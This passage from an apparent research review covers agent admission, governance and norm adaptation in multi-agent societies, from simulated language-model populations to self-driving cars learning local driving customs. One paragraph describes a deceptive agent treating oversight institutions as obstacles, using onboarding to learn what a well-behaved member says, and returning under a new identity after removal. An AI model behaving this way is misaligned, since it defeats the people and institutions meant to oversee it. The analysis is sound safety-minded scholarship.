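Ajmeri and colleagues propose a research programme for finding such signals but have not built or tested a system. Their paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas. Their goal is value-norm equilibrium, in which the members' values and the society's norms align, so that members can act on their values without breaking the norms. They think coming close to equilibrium may be enough and that some disobedience may even be desirable.

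Since people may comply out of fear, Ajmeri and colleagues want measures that distinguish fear from real acceptance, record minority as well as majority values, and show whether a mismatch is growing. They suggest collecting evidence from broken norms, falling trust and people's emotional responses to enforcement. They would also let members test a norm by breaking it in a low-risk way and giving their reasons. A newcomer could object openly this way, provided the host can tell a principled test from an ordinary breach with an excuse.

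To revise its norms, the host could then diagnose which norms or members contribute to the mismatch, generate candidate changes, let the affected parties deliberate, and put the chosen change into effect. Members would reconsider their values when they repeatedly found no way to satisfy both their values and the norms. Ajmeri and colleagues expect two tipping points, which nobody yet knows how to locate: one where changing values force the norms to change, and another where a successful norm permanently changes people's values.

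They also worry about speed, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose the norms give quiet a weight of 0.2 and a newcomer gives it 0.8. In each round, the host moves a share a of the way towards the newcomer's last position, and the newcomer moves a share b of the way towards the host's. Then

new gap = (1 − a − b) × old gap

When two parties adjust to each other's norms, the gap between them halves every round if each moves a quarter of the way, but if each moves all the way, they swap positions and stay just as far apart. Parties that are both eager to accommodate each other can therefore fail to agree, and a third party trying to learn the norms would find them different every round.

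Changing members' values deserves more suspicion than changing norms, because a host that can adjust what newcomers care about never has to fix a bad norm. Ajmeri and colleagues want each agent to consult its owner when necessary and want others to be able to audit any change in its values. These safeguards offer some protection, but they would protect the owner better than the people whom a bad norm harms.

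### Admission without a gatekeeper

The open internet has no single host to admit agents, enforce norms or change them. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) discusses OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people use to run their own agents. More than 770,000 of these agents have registered on a social network called Moltbook, though only about 12% were active when researchers studied it. Anyone with a GitHub account could publish skills for other agents to install, and one attack spread 1,184 malicious skills.

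Several designs begin by establishing an agent's identity. Under *AONA* (2026), a developer applies to a registry, which checks the application and issues the agent a unique identifier. A chain of certificates runs from a root authority through the registry to the agent. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) attaches the name of a trusted registry to the agent's name, so that others can find and verify the agent, and reports large-scale registration tests on a prototype. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) limits each registrar to the domains it has authority over, so that none can control admission for all agents. A registrar for medical agents, for example, could not admit a trading program.

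A certificate establishes who an agent is and who vouches for it, but not how it behaves. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) therefore proposes that every newcomer pass adversarial tests before certification. In its example, a currency-conversion program must handle ambiguous date formats in bank messages. This tests competence, but a competent program could still cheat its customers.

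Ruan's proposal comes closest to addressing values. It derives sixteen institutions from four functions that the sociologist Talcott Parsons held every viable society has to perform: securing resources, pursuing collective goals, coordinating its members and preserving its values. One institution would onboard new agents by passing them the society's norms before they enter shared spaces. Ruan wants onboarding to be mandatory, with behavioural screening and a record of each agent's lineage. Other institutions would define who may belong, grant membership and apply graduated sanctions, from warnings and reduced access up to suspension, removal and loss of a deposit.

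Under Ruan's proposal, agents would carry signed statements that they are aligned with the society's basic norms. Any institution could check such a statement, it would stay valid when the agent moved to another platform, and the issuer could withdraw it. The first statements would need a trusted issuer, and Ruan suggests starting with existing standards bodies and regulators. The agent's owner would also put down a deposit, which gives the owner a reason to be careful. But Ruan concedes that a rich owner can put down a large deposit for a badly prepared agent, while a poor owner may have little to deposit for an excellently prepared one. Admitting agents by the size of their deposits would therefore favor wealthy owners.

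To see how much of this already exists, Ruan divided the sixteen institutions into 64 functions and looked for each in OpenClaw. At most 19% were present, with a range of 17% to 30% under different assumptions. Ruan, who also created the framework, made these yes-or-no judgements from public documents, and describes the framework as a way of organising the problem, not a claim that evidence could refute. The results are better read as a list of missing parts than as a measure of how badly OpenClaw works.

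Ruan accepts the objection that a deceptive agent will treat these institutions as obstacles. Onboarding could even help such an agent by telling it what a well-behaved member is supposed to say. Ruan argues that enforcement has to withstand agents that try to defeat it, which makes the links between institutions important. Removing an agent achieves little if it can return under another name, so the institution that punishes agents has to share records with the one that checks identities. Ruan found no such coordination between OpenClaw's existing institutions.

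## How newcomers change the society they join

A newcomer that passes every check and breaks no rules can still change the society it joins, because residents may copy it. The newcomer may adopt local ways, the society may shift towards the newcomer's ways, or each may keep its own and the society may divide. Researchers have begun to study these outcomes in simulated societies of language-model agents, which choose actions by generating text in response to a description of their situation.

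### Committed minorities

Much research on conventions uses the naming game, in which random pairs of agents try to agree on a name for something. In the classic version, a speaker says a word it knows. If the listener also knows the word, both forget all their other words. Otherwise, the listener learns it. After enough meetings, the whole population uses the same word without anyone having organised it.

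*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) adapted the game for language models. Two agents each pick a letter from a list. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt describes its last five rounds but doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a population. With 24 agents and ten letters, each of the four models' populations converged on a single letter, three of them within about 15 rounds.

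When agents could choose only the letters Q and M, those with no memory picked each about equally often. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, settled on M, because a preference for it appears once agents have a history. After playing M and then Q and failing to match both times, a Llama 3.1 agent picked M next 85% of the time. After playing Q and then M with the same result, it picked Q only 45% of the time. A host that tested one agent before entry would probably miss this preference, because the agent's first choices look neutral.

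Ashery and colleagues tested whether a minority could overturn a settled convention. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, then introduced committed agents that always played the other. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent meetings ended in a match. The table shows how many committed agents this took, alongside the earlier runs in which a convention emerged freely.

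| Model | Free runs that settled on M | Population in the minority test | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without outside pressure, while the Llama 2 agents gave up M only when the "minority" made up two thirds of the population. A host therefore can't judge a minority's chances from its size alone. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical models with thresholds between 10% and 40%, a laboratory experiment that found a threshold of 25% in people, and observations of groups as small as 0.3% setting off large linguistic and social changes.

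Small groups can change a convention because each agent remembers only a few rounds, even though an agent earns more by switching only if over half its partners use the new letter. In a simplified example, every resident plays whichever letter its partners used most often in the last five rounds. With 5 committed agents in a population of 24, about 7% of residents will by chance meet committed agents at least three times in five rounds and switch. Other residents then meet the new letter more often, and the share using it rises to 13%, 19%, 26% and eventually 100%. With 3 committed agents, the share stalls at about 3%. A host that watched only its residents would then see almost no change, even though two more committed newcomers could change the convention.

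A manufacturer whose cars are all programmed to keep the same habit unintentionally creates a committed minority. But the experiment covers only conventions that people follow because others do, such as driving on the left. Drivers can refuse a passenger whatever other drivers do, so these thresholds don't indicate how many newcomers it would take to end a custom of refusing rides to a minority group.

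### Changing the mix of values

Newcomers' values can also affect a society even when nobody copies them. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a town of 25 residents, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each resident needs about one unit of resources a day to survive. Residents can work in one of three factories, whose workers share the output equally. They can also send messages, give resources away, attack others for theirs, or spend resources to create a new resident. The researchers added a few sentences to the prompt to strengthen or suppress one of Schwartz's ten basic values, and ran each condition three times.

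When every resident lacked benevolence (concern for the people close to them) or security, the population soon collapsed. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low, and suppressing tradition produced a brief boom.

Zhang and colleagues then applied a value condition to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the residents in towns that started with 15. Some results changed abruptly between levels, but the paper is inconsistent about where. The tipping point is about 25% for suppressed benevolence in the main text and about 50% for benevolence in the appendix. The experiment can show that changing only some residents is sometimes enough to ruin a town, but with three runs per level and levels 25 percentage points apart, it can't show how many newcomers a host can safely admit.

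The researchers also estimated how large a loss a town could absorb. In their analysis, a town has a stable population and a lower threshold, below which it tends to shrink until it collapses. Without any intervention, the gap between the two was 19 residents. When half the residents lacked benevolence, the gap fell to 5.4. Suppressing tradition in half of them widened it slightly, to 21.4. Suppressing the desire for power narrowed it to 11.2, even though emphasising power also harmed the town. In the logs, agents without that desire enforced equality so strongly that they weakened the incentive to expand. A host that screened out every ambitious newcomer might therefore make its society more fragile.

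These towns had their mix of values from the start, so the results compare different societies rather than follow one society as outsiders arrive. The closest evidence on arrivals is a remark by Zhang and colleagues, based on sample logs and not measured, that communities emphasising tradition favoured established networks and integrated outsiders conservatively. The outsiders were also residents whom existing members had paid to create, not agents from elsewhere. In the log printed for this case, a resident gives resident 27 a gift and puts community strength ahead of exploring or creating new residents. If that town started with 25 residents, number 27 was a newcomer and was treated well. The log is therefore better evidence that traditional towns create few newcomers than that they exclude them.

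### How one agent's values spread

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how far agents' stated values shift when they read each other's answers. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each of 56 values and had a language model score the replies from 0 to 10, with 10 as the strongest endorsement. The agent under test replied after reading answers from five others, some of which the researchers had pushed to one extreme. They then fitted the line

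y = βx + c

where x is the average score of the answers the agent read and y is its own score. If β is 0, the agent ignores the others, and if β is 1, it moves as far as their average does.

Averaged over all the values, β ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 to 0.61 for Google's Gemma 3. If the score of one newcomer among an agent's five neighbours rises from 0 to 10 on some value, the neighbours' average rises by 2. The line predicts that a Llama agent's score will then rise by about 0.6 and a Gemma agent's by about 1.2. The shift also depended on the value. In tests on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, scores for friendship and self-discipline hardly changed, while scores for preserving one's public image and being influential changed a lot. Agents also shifted further when their neighbours expressed the same value in varied ways than when they all gave similar answers.

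To track how a change in values spreads, Liu and colleagues arranged agents in layers of five, with each layer reading the previous layer's answers, and altered only the first layer. They compared values with β of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. If each layer passed on exactly the fraction β of the shift, 94%, 21% and 2% of the original shift would remain after three further layers. The experiment showed the same pattern, with the highest-β value persisting and the lowest-β value fading almost at once. Altering a single agent had a larger effect if that agent was central and its answers could reach many others, and a smaller effect if it read many unaltered answers, which diluted the change.

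They also tested a writing team in which one agent planned a text, another drafted it and a third revised it. When only the planner received a value-laden instruction, its influence reached the final text almost undiminished. A host might therefore let a newcomer draft or revise before letting it plan. However, each agent in these networks is a single call to a model, so the experiments don't show whether a shift would last until the agent's next task.

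*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) found that agents' values changed little with longer acquaintance. About 1,200 agents received profiles drawn from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Each agent had about six conversations, on topics such as the retirement age, with agents from other cultural backgrounds. It kept summaries of earlier conversations and was prompted to consider whether it wanted to move its partner towards its own values. No newcomer entered an established group, so the study tests how well agents express and keep their assigned values. The table uses the stricter of two scoring schemes.

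| Model | Expressed assigned values in first two conversations | Drifted later | Expressed assigned values without demographic details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.0% |

The agents may have been influenced despite the low drift. Atif and colleagues compared the first two conversations with the whole history, which includes those two, so a late change would partly average out. More than half the agents also never expressed their assigned values properly, so what stayed stable may have been the model's own tendencies. The final column comes from 82 agents whose prompts gave their values but not details such as age, religion or country. Two of the models did much better without these details, which were meant to make the agents realistic but had apparently interfered with their values.

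### Conforming, shifting or splitting

A newcomer is most likely to conform if its builder lets it adapt and the residents already agree. In the naming game, Llama 3.1 agents that failed to match in their first meeting switched letters 97% of the time. Such a newcomer would probably adopt a settled convention after one or two failures. Hearing from many residents should also make it more likely to conform, since unaltered answers diluted the altered ones in Liu and colleagues' networks.

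The host society is more likely to change when newcomers don't adapt, arrive in sufficient numbers and promote something residents find easy to adopt. A central position can partly make up for small numbers, as it did for the planner in the writing team. Rewards matter too. Ashery and colleagues' agents lost points whenever they failed to match, while those in Atif and colleagues' study gained nothing by agreeing and started each conversation with their assigned values in the prompt. These differences may explain why the first population changed readily and the second hardly changed.

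A lasting division can occur when newcomers refuse to adapt but are too few to change the convention. Suppose 4 of the 24 agents in a Claude population are committed to the new letter, one short of the threshold, and every resident keeps the old one. The committed agents then fail to match in 87% of their meetings and the residents in 17%. Both groups would match more often if they met only their own members. The experiment paired agents at random, however, so it could produce a mixed population but not separate communities.

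Residents of Zhang and colleagues' town could choose whom to contact. The researchers measured the share of residents in the largest group whose members could all reach each other through chains of messages. Emphasising power reduced this share from 0.95 to 0.80, and cooperation fell relative to betrayal. This is some evidence that agents competing for dominance can fragment a society, although residents outside the largest group may have been isolated rather than part of a rival group.

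### Agents that share one model

Each of Ashery and colleagues' populations used a single model, so every member had the same hidden leanings. This makes them a poor guide to a society of independently built agents. If half the agents favoured M after a run of failures and half favoured Q, the leanings might cancel out and leave a convention that is easier or harder to tip. The thresholds differ so widely, even between versions of Llama, that none can be assumed to apply to a mixed population. The models are also several generations old.

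Different builders may still use the same model, in which case a leaning their agents share is a real feature of the society. Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns when they replaced GPT-4o with a Mistral model, but warn that the exact thresholds depend on the model. These experiments are therefore more useful for showing a host what to watch for, such as sudden tipping and the effects of a central position, than for setting a limit on admissions.

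These simulations are weaker evidence about people. An agent that fails to express its assigned values in its first two conversations can't show how a person with those values would respond to newcomers. The makeup of the groups was also distorted. About 20% of Atif and colleagues' profiles were moderate on both of the dimensions they studied, but by the end only 7% to 13% of agents came across that way. A simulated city could therefore lack many of the moderate residents who might have accommodated both sides. To learn how human drivers react to automated cars, researchers have to observe real roads.

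### What a host can track

A host should start measuring before the newcomers arrive and keep separate figures for newcomers and residents. Suppose 100 residents break a give-way norm at 5% of junctions, and 20 newcomers arrive who break it at 30%. If everyone drives equally often, the overall breach rate rises to 9.2%. It would also be 9.2% if the newcomers broke the norm at 5% of junctions and the residents' rate had risen to 10%. The host therefore can't tell from the overall rate whether the newcomers haven't conformed or the residents have changed. To tell whether the newcomers caused a change in the residents, the host can compare the district with a similar one the newcomers haven't entered.

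For conventions, the host can record how often residents use the newcomers' version with newcomers and with each other. A resident who uses it only with newcomers is accommodating them, while one who uses it with other residents has probably adopted it. The host also needs to count the newcomers that never adapt, because residents' behaviour may barely change until the convention tips. Waiting for clear evidence could be a mistake, since expelling the newcomers afterwards won't necessarily restore the old convention. Most of the conventions in Ashery and colleagues' populations were stable once everyone followed them. Q was an exception among the Llama 3.1 agents, who would presumably return to M as soon as the agents committed to Q had left.

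Societies near a tipping point may also recover more slowly from small disturbances. Zhang and colleagues tested this by correlating a town's departure from its average population each day with its departure the day before. The correlation was 0.985 normally, 0.993 when half the residents lacked benevolence and 0.958 when half rejected tradition. If each day's departure were that fraction of the previous day's, it would halve in about 46, 99 and 16 days respectively. The researchers could detect these small differences because they pooled thousands of pairs of days from many runs. A host watching only one society would struggle to distinguish 0.985 from 0.993 in time to act.

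Values are harder to track than behaviour, but a host can ask artificial agents the same questions before and after entry, as Liu and colleagues did. It could ask most often about the values that spread easily. The answers show only what an agent expresses, so the host should check them against what the agent does. The host should also measure the agent's values itself at entry rather than rely on the builder's description. Otherwise, it might blame its own society for changing a newcomer that never held the values its builder described.

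## Adapting a self-driving car to local driving

Before a self-driving car can fit in with a new city's drivers, its builder has to find out how they drive. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures a driving culture by drivers' speed, acceleration, frequency of lane changes, and time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide at their current speeds. This definition excludes individual drivers' quirks. It also excludes road signs and road layout, though the car has to handle those too.

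### Measuring how people drive

Following distance is one of the easier driving habits to measure because a car's sensors can log it continuously. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (Huang, Zhang and Peng, 2018) analysed about 161,000 stretches of car-following from a project based in Ann Arbor, Michigan. On average, drivers stayed 1.42 seconds behind the car ahead on highways and 2.07 seconds behind on local roads. Comparing one city's highways with another's local roads could therefore make the effect of road type look like a cultural difference.

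The same project showed that drivers in free-flowing traffic kept close to the posted limit on local roads but drove well above it on highways. A car that obeyed a 45-mile-per-hour highway limit would therefore be much slower than the traffic around it.

Differences between public datasets can also mislead. *FollowNet* (2023) compared car-following in five datasets. Waymo's data, which came mostly from city streets, had the lowest speeds. Lyft's had the longest time gaps, which *FollowNet* attributes to driver-assistance systems.

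Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, made a fairer comparison by fitting one model of a driver to logs from four cities in a single dataset, nuPlan. For each city, they searched for the settings that made simulated cars move most like the logged ones. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes this model as essentially adaptive cruise control, since it sets a car's speed from its distance to the car ahead. The last column below is calculated from Vasudevan and colleagues' results, using the model's rule that a driver at a steady speed aims for a gap equal to the minimum gap plus speed times headway.

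| City | Minimum gap (m) | Headway (s) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Maximum braking (m/s²) | Gap aimed for at 5 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Singapore | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Vasudevan and colleagues call Boston's drivers more aggressive than Pittsburgh's because they leave smaller minimum gaps. But the fitted Boston driver follows more closely than the Pittsburgh one only below 1 m/s, when traffic is barely moving. At 5 m/s (18 km/h), it leaves nearly twice as much room. The settings therefore have to be read together, and a builder who copied only the minimum gap could make a car follow closely at speeds where Boston drivers leave more room.

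Behaviour also varies within a city, as when people tailgate downtown and hang back on the highway. Vasudevan and colleagues therefore sorted the logs into 16 clusters of similar behaviour, regardless of city. Their planner tracks nearby vehicles for two seconds, predicts which cluster describes them, simulates how they would react to several possible manoeuvres and picks the best one. On hard test scenarios, it scored 78.9 out of 100 with the clusters and 78.0 with four city models. An earlier planner that assumed other vehicles would keep a constant speed scored 75.2. The car can use local habits to predict other drivers without adopting those habits itself.

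Yielding is harder to measure than following distance, because the log has to show who had priority and whether they gave it up. In Pittsburgh, drivers going straight often let the first oncoming car turn left in front of them when a light turns green, although Pennsylvania law requires the turning driver to wait. *NuPlan* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, lists Pittsburgh's own order of precedence for left turns among the driving challenges in its four cities.

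Pedestrians also adjust to how readily drivers yield. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes moving a simulated pedestrian to a place where drivers yield more and adapting it with further training. Traffic in the new setting was also slower and sparser, so the experiment can't show how much of the adjustment was a response to drivers yielding more.

International comparisons have the same problem. In the highway recordings that the data-light study uses, German cars mostly travel at 15 to 45 m/s, while Chinese and American cars mostly travel at 0 to 25 m/s. But the Chinese recordings come from a project on traffic jams, and the slowest third of drivers in them average 2.3 m/s (about 8 km/h), which reflects congestion rather than driving culture. About 32% of the Chinese trajectories and 29% of the American ones include a lane change, a small difference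 that could also depend on how long a stretch of road each recording covers.

### Copying the cars nearby

A car could skip all this measurement and do whatever the vehicles around it are doing. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car an incentive to copy its neighbours when they agree with each other. At each step, the car maximises

its ordinary reward − β × (sum of distance from the group's average / variance within the group)

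The sum covers several features of movement, such as direction and distance travelled, and several groups, such as the cars in the same lane. β is the weight given to conformity, which Landolfi and Dragan set to 1. Dividing by the variance gives more weight to features that vary less within a group. If everyone drives at the same speed but in different directions, the car matches the speed and ignores the directions.

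The method worked in three of the four scenarios. The car copied the cars ahead when they swerved around a stalled vehicle it couldn't detect, moved over for an ambulance although it had no rule about ambulances, and sped up when everyone else was slightly over the speed limit. In the fourth, it followed three cars ahead of it off the highway, although its route continued straight.

The formula divides the car's distance from the group's average movement by the variance of the group's movements. Suppose staying on the highway puts the car 0.3 away from that average (an invented number), and the three cars move so alike that their variance is 0.01. The penalty for staying on is then 0.3/0.01 = 30, and the car exits if the penalty for missing its route is only 5. With a variance of 1, the penalty for staying on would be 0.3 and the car would keep to its route. Three drivers may agree because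 of an obstacle, a local norm or a shared destination, and the algorithm treats these cases the same way.

Landolfi and Dragan chose not to have the car reason about causes, because a builder can't list everything that might make people swerve. Copying other drivers therefore helps most with hazards nobody anticipated, but it also makes the car copy coincidences. They add that with enough features, the car will always find something to follow.

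People who watched videos of the scenarios mostly forgave the wrong exit. A second study removed the stalled vehicle, so the copying car had no crash to avoid, but 83% still preferred to ride in it and 91% preferred to share the road with it. The reported statistics imply only 12 participants, and a missed turning is less annoying on video than in a real car.

### Looking up the local rules

Conformity at least requires somebody to conform to. On an empty road, a car has to know the rules itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, introduced LLaDA, a system that looks up traffic rules in the local driver's handbook. It works entirely in text, using GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI:

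1. LLaDA receives the car's current plan, the handbook, a description of the scene, and a note of anything unexpected, such as "someone honks at me".
2. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords from the plan and the unexpected event.
3. LLaDA finds the paragraphs of the handbook that contain those keywords.
4. GPT-4 reads these paragraphs and rewrites the plan, and a separate motion planner turns the new plan into a path.

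In one example, a driver licensed in California is about to turn right at a red light in New York City and gets honked at. LLaDA searches the handbook, finds the city's ban on such turns, and generates an instruction not to turn. The search matters because irrelevant parts of the handbook can make the model's answers worse.

To test the effect on driving paths, Li and colleagues took a planner trained on data from Singapore, where people drive on the left, and ran it on recorded scenes from Boston. LLaDA reduced the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. These gains are tiny for a move that includes changing sides of the road. The other vehicles followed their recorded movements and did not react to the planned paths.

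Li and colleagues also asked 24 people to judge LLaDA's instructions in eight situations. Participants judged that the instruction strictly followed the local law in about 70% of their answers, and that it was very or extremely helpful in 83%. In at least one answer in eight, therefore, they rated an instruction as highly helpful but not as strictly lawful. In another check, LLaDA gave no dangerous advice in 50 examples of each of four situations that are among the easiest in any driving handbook: a stop sign, a red light, heavy rain and a crossing pedestrian. Fifty examples without an error are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

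LLaDA was too slow to run inside a moving car's control loop. It also depended on accurate descriptions of the scene, which the vision model of the time sometimes failed to provide. It couldn't detect unexpected situations by itself, so somebody had to ask it for help.

Much of the later work relies on driving data or simulation instead. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that LLaDA handles explicit rules well but reports that it struggles with movements that depend on the shape of the road, which no law spells out. The paper also describes RoCA, a 2025 method, as fine-tuning a planner on the most informative local data, which makes adapting it more efficient. Wayve, a British self-driving company, has shown that a large driving model can transfer without local examples to cities similar to those it trained on,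 but the company still has to collect demonstrations for cities with distinctly different traffic patterns.

### Recalibrating on a little local data

The data-light study aims to make those demonstrations go further. It separates driving into an archetype, meaning whatever drivers everywhere have in common, and a set of weights that represents one local culture. The program values an action a in a situation s at

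Q(s, a) = w₁Ψ₁(s, a) + w₂Ψ₂(s, a) + … + w₁₂Ψ₁₂(s, a)

where the twelve Ψ terms are the archetype and the twelve w terms are the local weights. It resembles the weighted sum that earlier represented an agent's values, but these terms have no labels such as safety or courtesy. A neural network finds whichever twelve quantities help it reproduce the recorded driving.

In the first stage of training, the researchers set all twelve weights to 1 and trained the archetype on the full German highway dataset. The network takes as input the car's speed and acceleration, and its time to collision in eight directions, over four consecutive frames. It learns to output the acceleration that the human driver used. In the second stage, the researchers froze the archetype and adjusted only the twelve weights on a small sample of local data. Because so few weights are adjusted, the program needs much less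 data than a network trained from scratch.

The sample was 1.33% of the Chinese data or 2.2% of the American data. The study's test distances were 6,541 km in China and 5,068 km in the United States. If these percentages apply to distance, the samples were about 87 km and 111 km.

The researchers compared the adapted German model with the original and with a standard neural network trained only on local data. The table shows the difference in seconds between each model's times to collision and those of local drivers in 100 randomly selected cases.

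| Model | Error in China (s) | Error in the USA (s) |
|---|---|---|
| German model, unchanged | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| German model, recalibrated | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| Local network, 30% of local data | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Local network, 80% of local data | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Lane changes showed a similar pattern. The recalibrated model changed lanes in 32% of Chinese trajectories and 29% of American ones, about as often as local drivers. A network trained on 5% of the local data changed lanes in 53% and 56%, and came within one percentage point of local drivers only when trained on all of the data.

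The first two rows of the table give the fairest comparison, because they show the same model before and after it was given local data. The local network is a weaker baseline, since it had no German data. Testing a network trained in Germany and then fine-tuned on the same small sample would show whether the split into archetype and weights causes the difference in performance.

The results for driving style are less convincing. The researchers sorted drivers into conservative, moderate and aggressive groups by speed and acceleration. In China, the unchanged German model matched each group's average speed to within 0.3 m/s, as did the recalibrated one. In the United States, recalibration slightly increased the error in acceleration, from 0.4 to 0.46 m/s². The study also reports a root-mean-square speed error of 0.004 m/s for the recalibrated model in China, but its group averages are off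 by 0.1 to 0.3 m/s. The root-mean-square error over the same drivers can't be that much smaller than the errors in the group averages, so one of these figures must be wrong or on a different scale.

### Practising on a map

For cities with no suitable recordings, Wang and colleagues propose NOMAD, which adapts a car using only the city's lane map, speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. The car practises in a simulated version of the new city, where copies of the same program drive all the other cars.

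In the main experiment, a program first learned to drive by imitating 3,200 recorded scenes from Boston. NOMAD then generated 25,600 traffic scenes on maps of Singapore by placing cars on lanes at random and giving each a destination. The cars earned 1 point for reaching their goal and lost 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. To stop them from finding strange ways to score, the program maximised

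expected reward − 0.08 × (divergence from the Boston driver's behaviour)

The second term penalises the car for giving up actions that the Boston driver would probably take. The car therefore keeps its human-like habits except where they work badly on the new map. Training ran for a billion steps, which took 72 hours on an NVIDIA A100 chip.

Wang and colleagues tested the result on 800 held-out scenes from Singapore. The realism score measures how closely simulated movements match those of human drivers in speed, distance from other vehicles and use of the road. The table gives a range for NOMAD because the balance between success and realism differs between stages of training.

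| Driver tested in Singapore | Reached its goal | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Boston, unchanged | 42% | 0.68 |
| Trained to imitate 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Human drivers' paths, replayed | 88% | 0.81 |

NOMAD's top success rate is higher than that of the replayed human paths, but this doesn't mean it drives better than people. Converting those paths into the simulator's limited set of movements lost some accuracy.

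In further tests, practising in Boston instead of on Singapore's map helped much less. Training from scratch on Singapore's map, with no human driving to imitate, produced a nearly perfect success rate but less realistic movement. A version with access to 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes did only modestly better than NOMAD. NOMAD also improved results when the researchers moved a program from Singapore to Boston and to Pittsburgh.

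The share of failed attempts fell from 57.7% to 7.7%, and 35 of those 50 percentage points came from the car leaving the road less often. Failures that involved a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. In one test of the reverse move, from Singapore to Boston, an unadapted car kept to the left and hit an oncoming vehicle head-on within four seconds. After practising on the map, the cars kept to the right.

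The test gave the car few chances to show whether it could get along with other drivers. The typical test scene lasted nine seconds and had three vehicles, only about half of them moving. In the main results, NOMAD also drove every moving vehicle, so its cars never interacted with local drivers. The realism score can pick up some effects of local culture on movement, but it doesn't directly assess signals, horns or courteous gestures. Wang and colleagues concede that local driving culture and social conventions are still hard to capture from maps alone.

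The method needs no human demonstrations, but the experiments used some local traffic data. The researchers estimated Singapore's traffic density from recorded scenes. Their maps lacked speed limits, so they used the highest speed recorded at the start of a scene in place of the limit. A builder could get both figures from traffic sensors and road signs. Moderate errors in the density estimate hardly affected the results, but large ones reduced the success rate.

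### One left turn in Pittsburgh

Suppose the car is first in line at a red light in Pittsburgh, waiting to turn left. The turn is unprotected, meaning oncoming traffic gets a green light at the same time. When the light changes, the oncoming driver stays put and flashes their headlights. The car comes from a city where turning drivers always wait, so it waits too, and for a moment neither vehicle moves.

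LLaDA would probably search the Pennsylvania handbook for "left turn", find that turning drivers must yield, and return advice to wait. That advice is legally correct but doesn't help with the flashing headlights. Li and colleagues tested LLaDA on a similar case, an unprotected right turn in Singapore, and it returned an instruction to yield to all other traffic and pedestrians. The instruction covers the written rule but not how large a gap local drivers consider big enough.

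Recalibration on highway recordings would teach the car how closely people in the Pittsburgh area follow each other, but nothing about left turns. Recordings from junctions would help only if the sample included courtesy turns. If a full dataset included 300 of them, a random 1.33% of it would include about four. The network's inputs also leave out traffic lights and headlights, so it couldn't distinguish a driver who was giving way from one who was slow to start. And because the German archetype comes from roads where nobody turns across oncoming traffic, it may contain nothing relevant for the new weights to adjust.

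In self-play, the car would practise the turn on a map of the actual junction and learn to complete it without hitting copies of itself. But either the turning car or the oncoming one can wait, and both arrangements avoid a collision. The map doesn't show which one Pittsburgh uses, and the penalty for departing from old habits favours the custom of the car's home city. The custom also applies only at the moment the light changes, and the inputs that Wang and colleagues list don't include the light's colour. Lerer and Peysakhovich's approach of adding a few recordings of residents to self-play could teach the car which arrangement to follow, provided the recordings showed this kind of turn.

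If the copying car were first in line, it would have no car ahead to follow. If it were second, the first car's turn would give it an incentive to turn too, even though the custom covers only the first car. Its separate incentive to avoid collisions would have to keep it from turning.

The custom matters just as much when the self-driving car is going straight. A Pittsburgh driver who expects to be let through first may start turning as soon as the light changes, while the self-driving car accelerates because it has the right of way. The car only has to predict the local custom to avoid that crash. Whether it should also let others turn first, or turn first when another driver lets it, depends on whether an illegal habit is worth copying.

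| | LLaDA | Data-light recalibration | NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data needed | Driver's handbook and a description of the scene | 1.33% or 2.2% of a highway dataset | Lane map, speed limits and rough traffic density |
| Written rules | Those its keyword search finds | Only as far as the recorded drivers obey them | Which side to drive on and where the lanes go |
| Unwritten conventions | Only those the handbook mentions | Speed, following and lane changes on highways | Whatever self-play settles on, which may not be local |
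| Safety evidence | A tiny fall in collisions on recorded scenes | Times to collision close to those of local drivers | Fewer failures from collisions and leaving the road in simulation |

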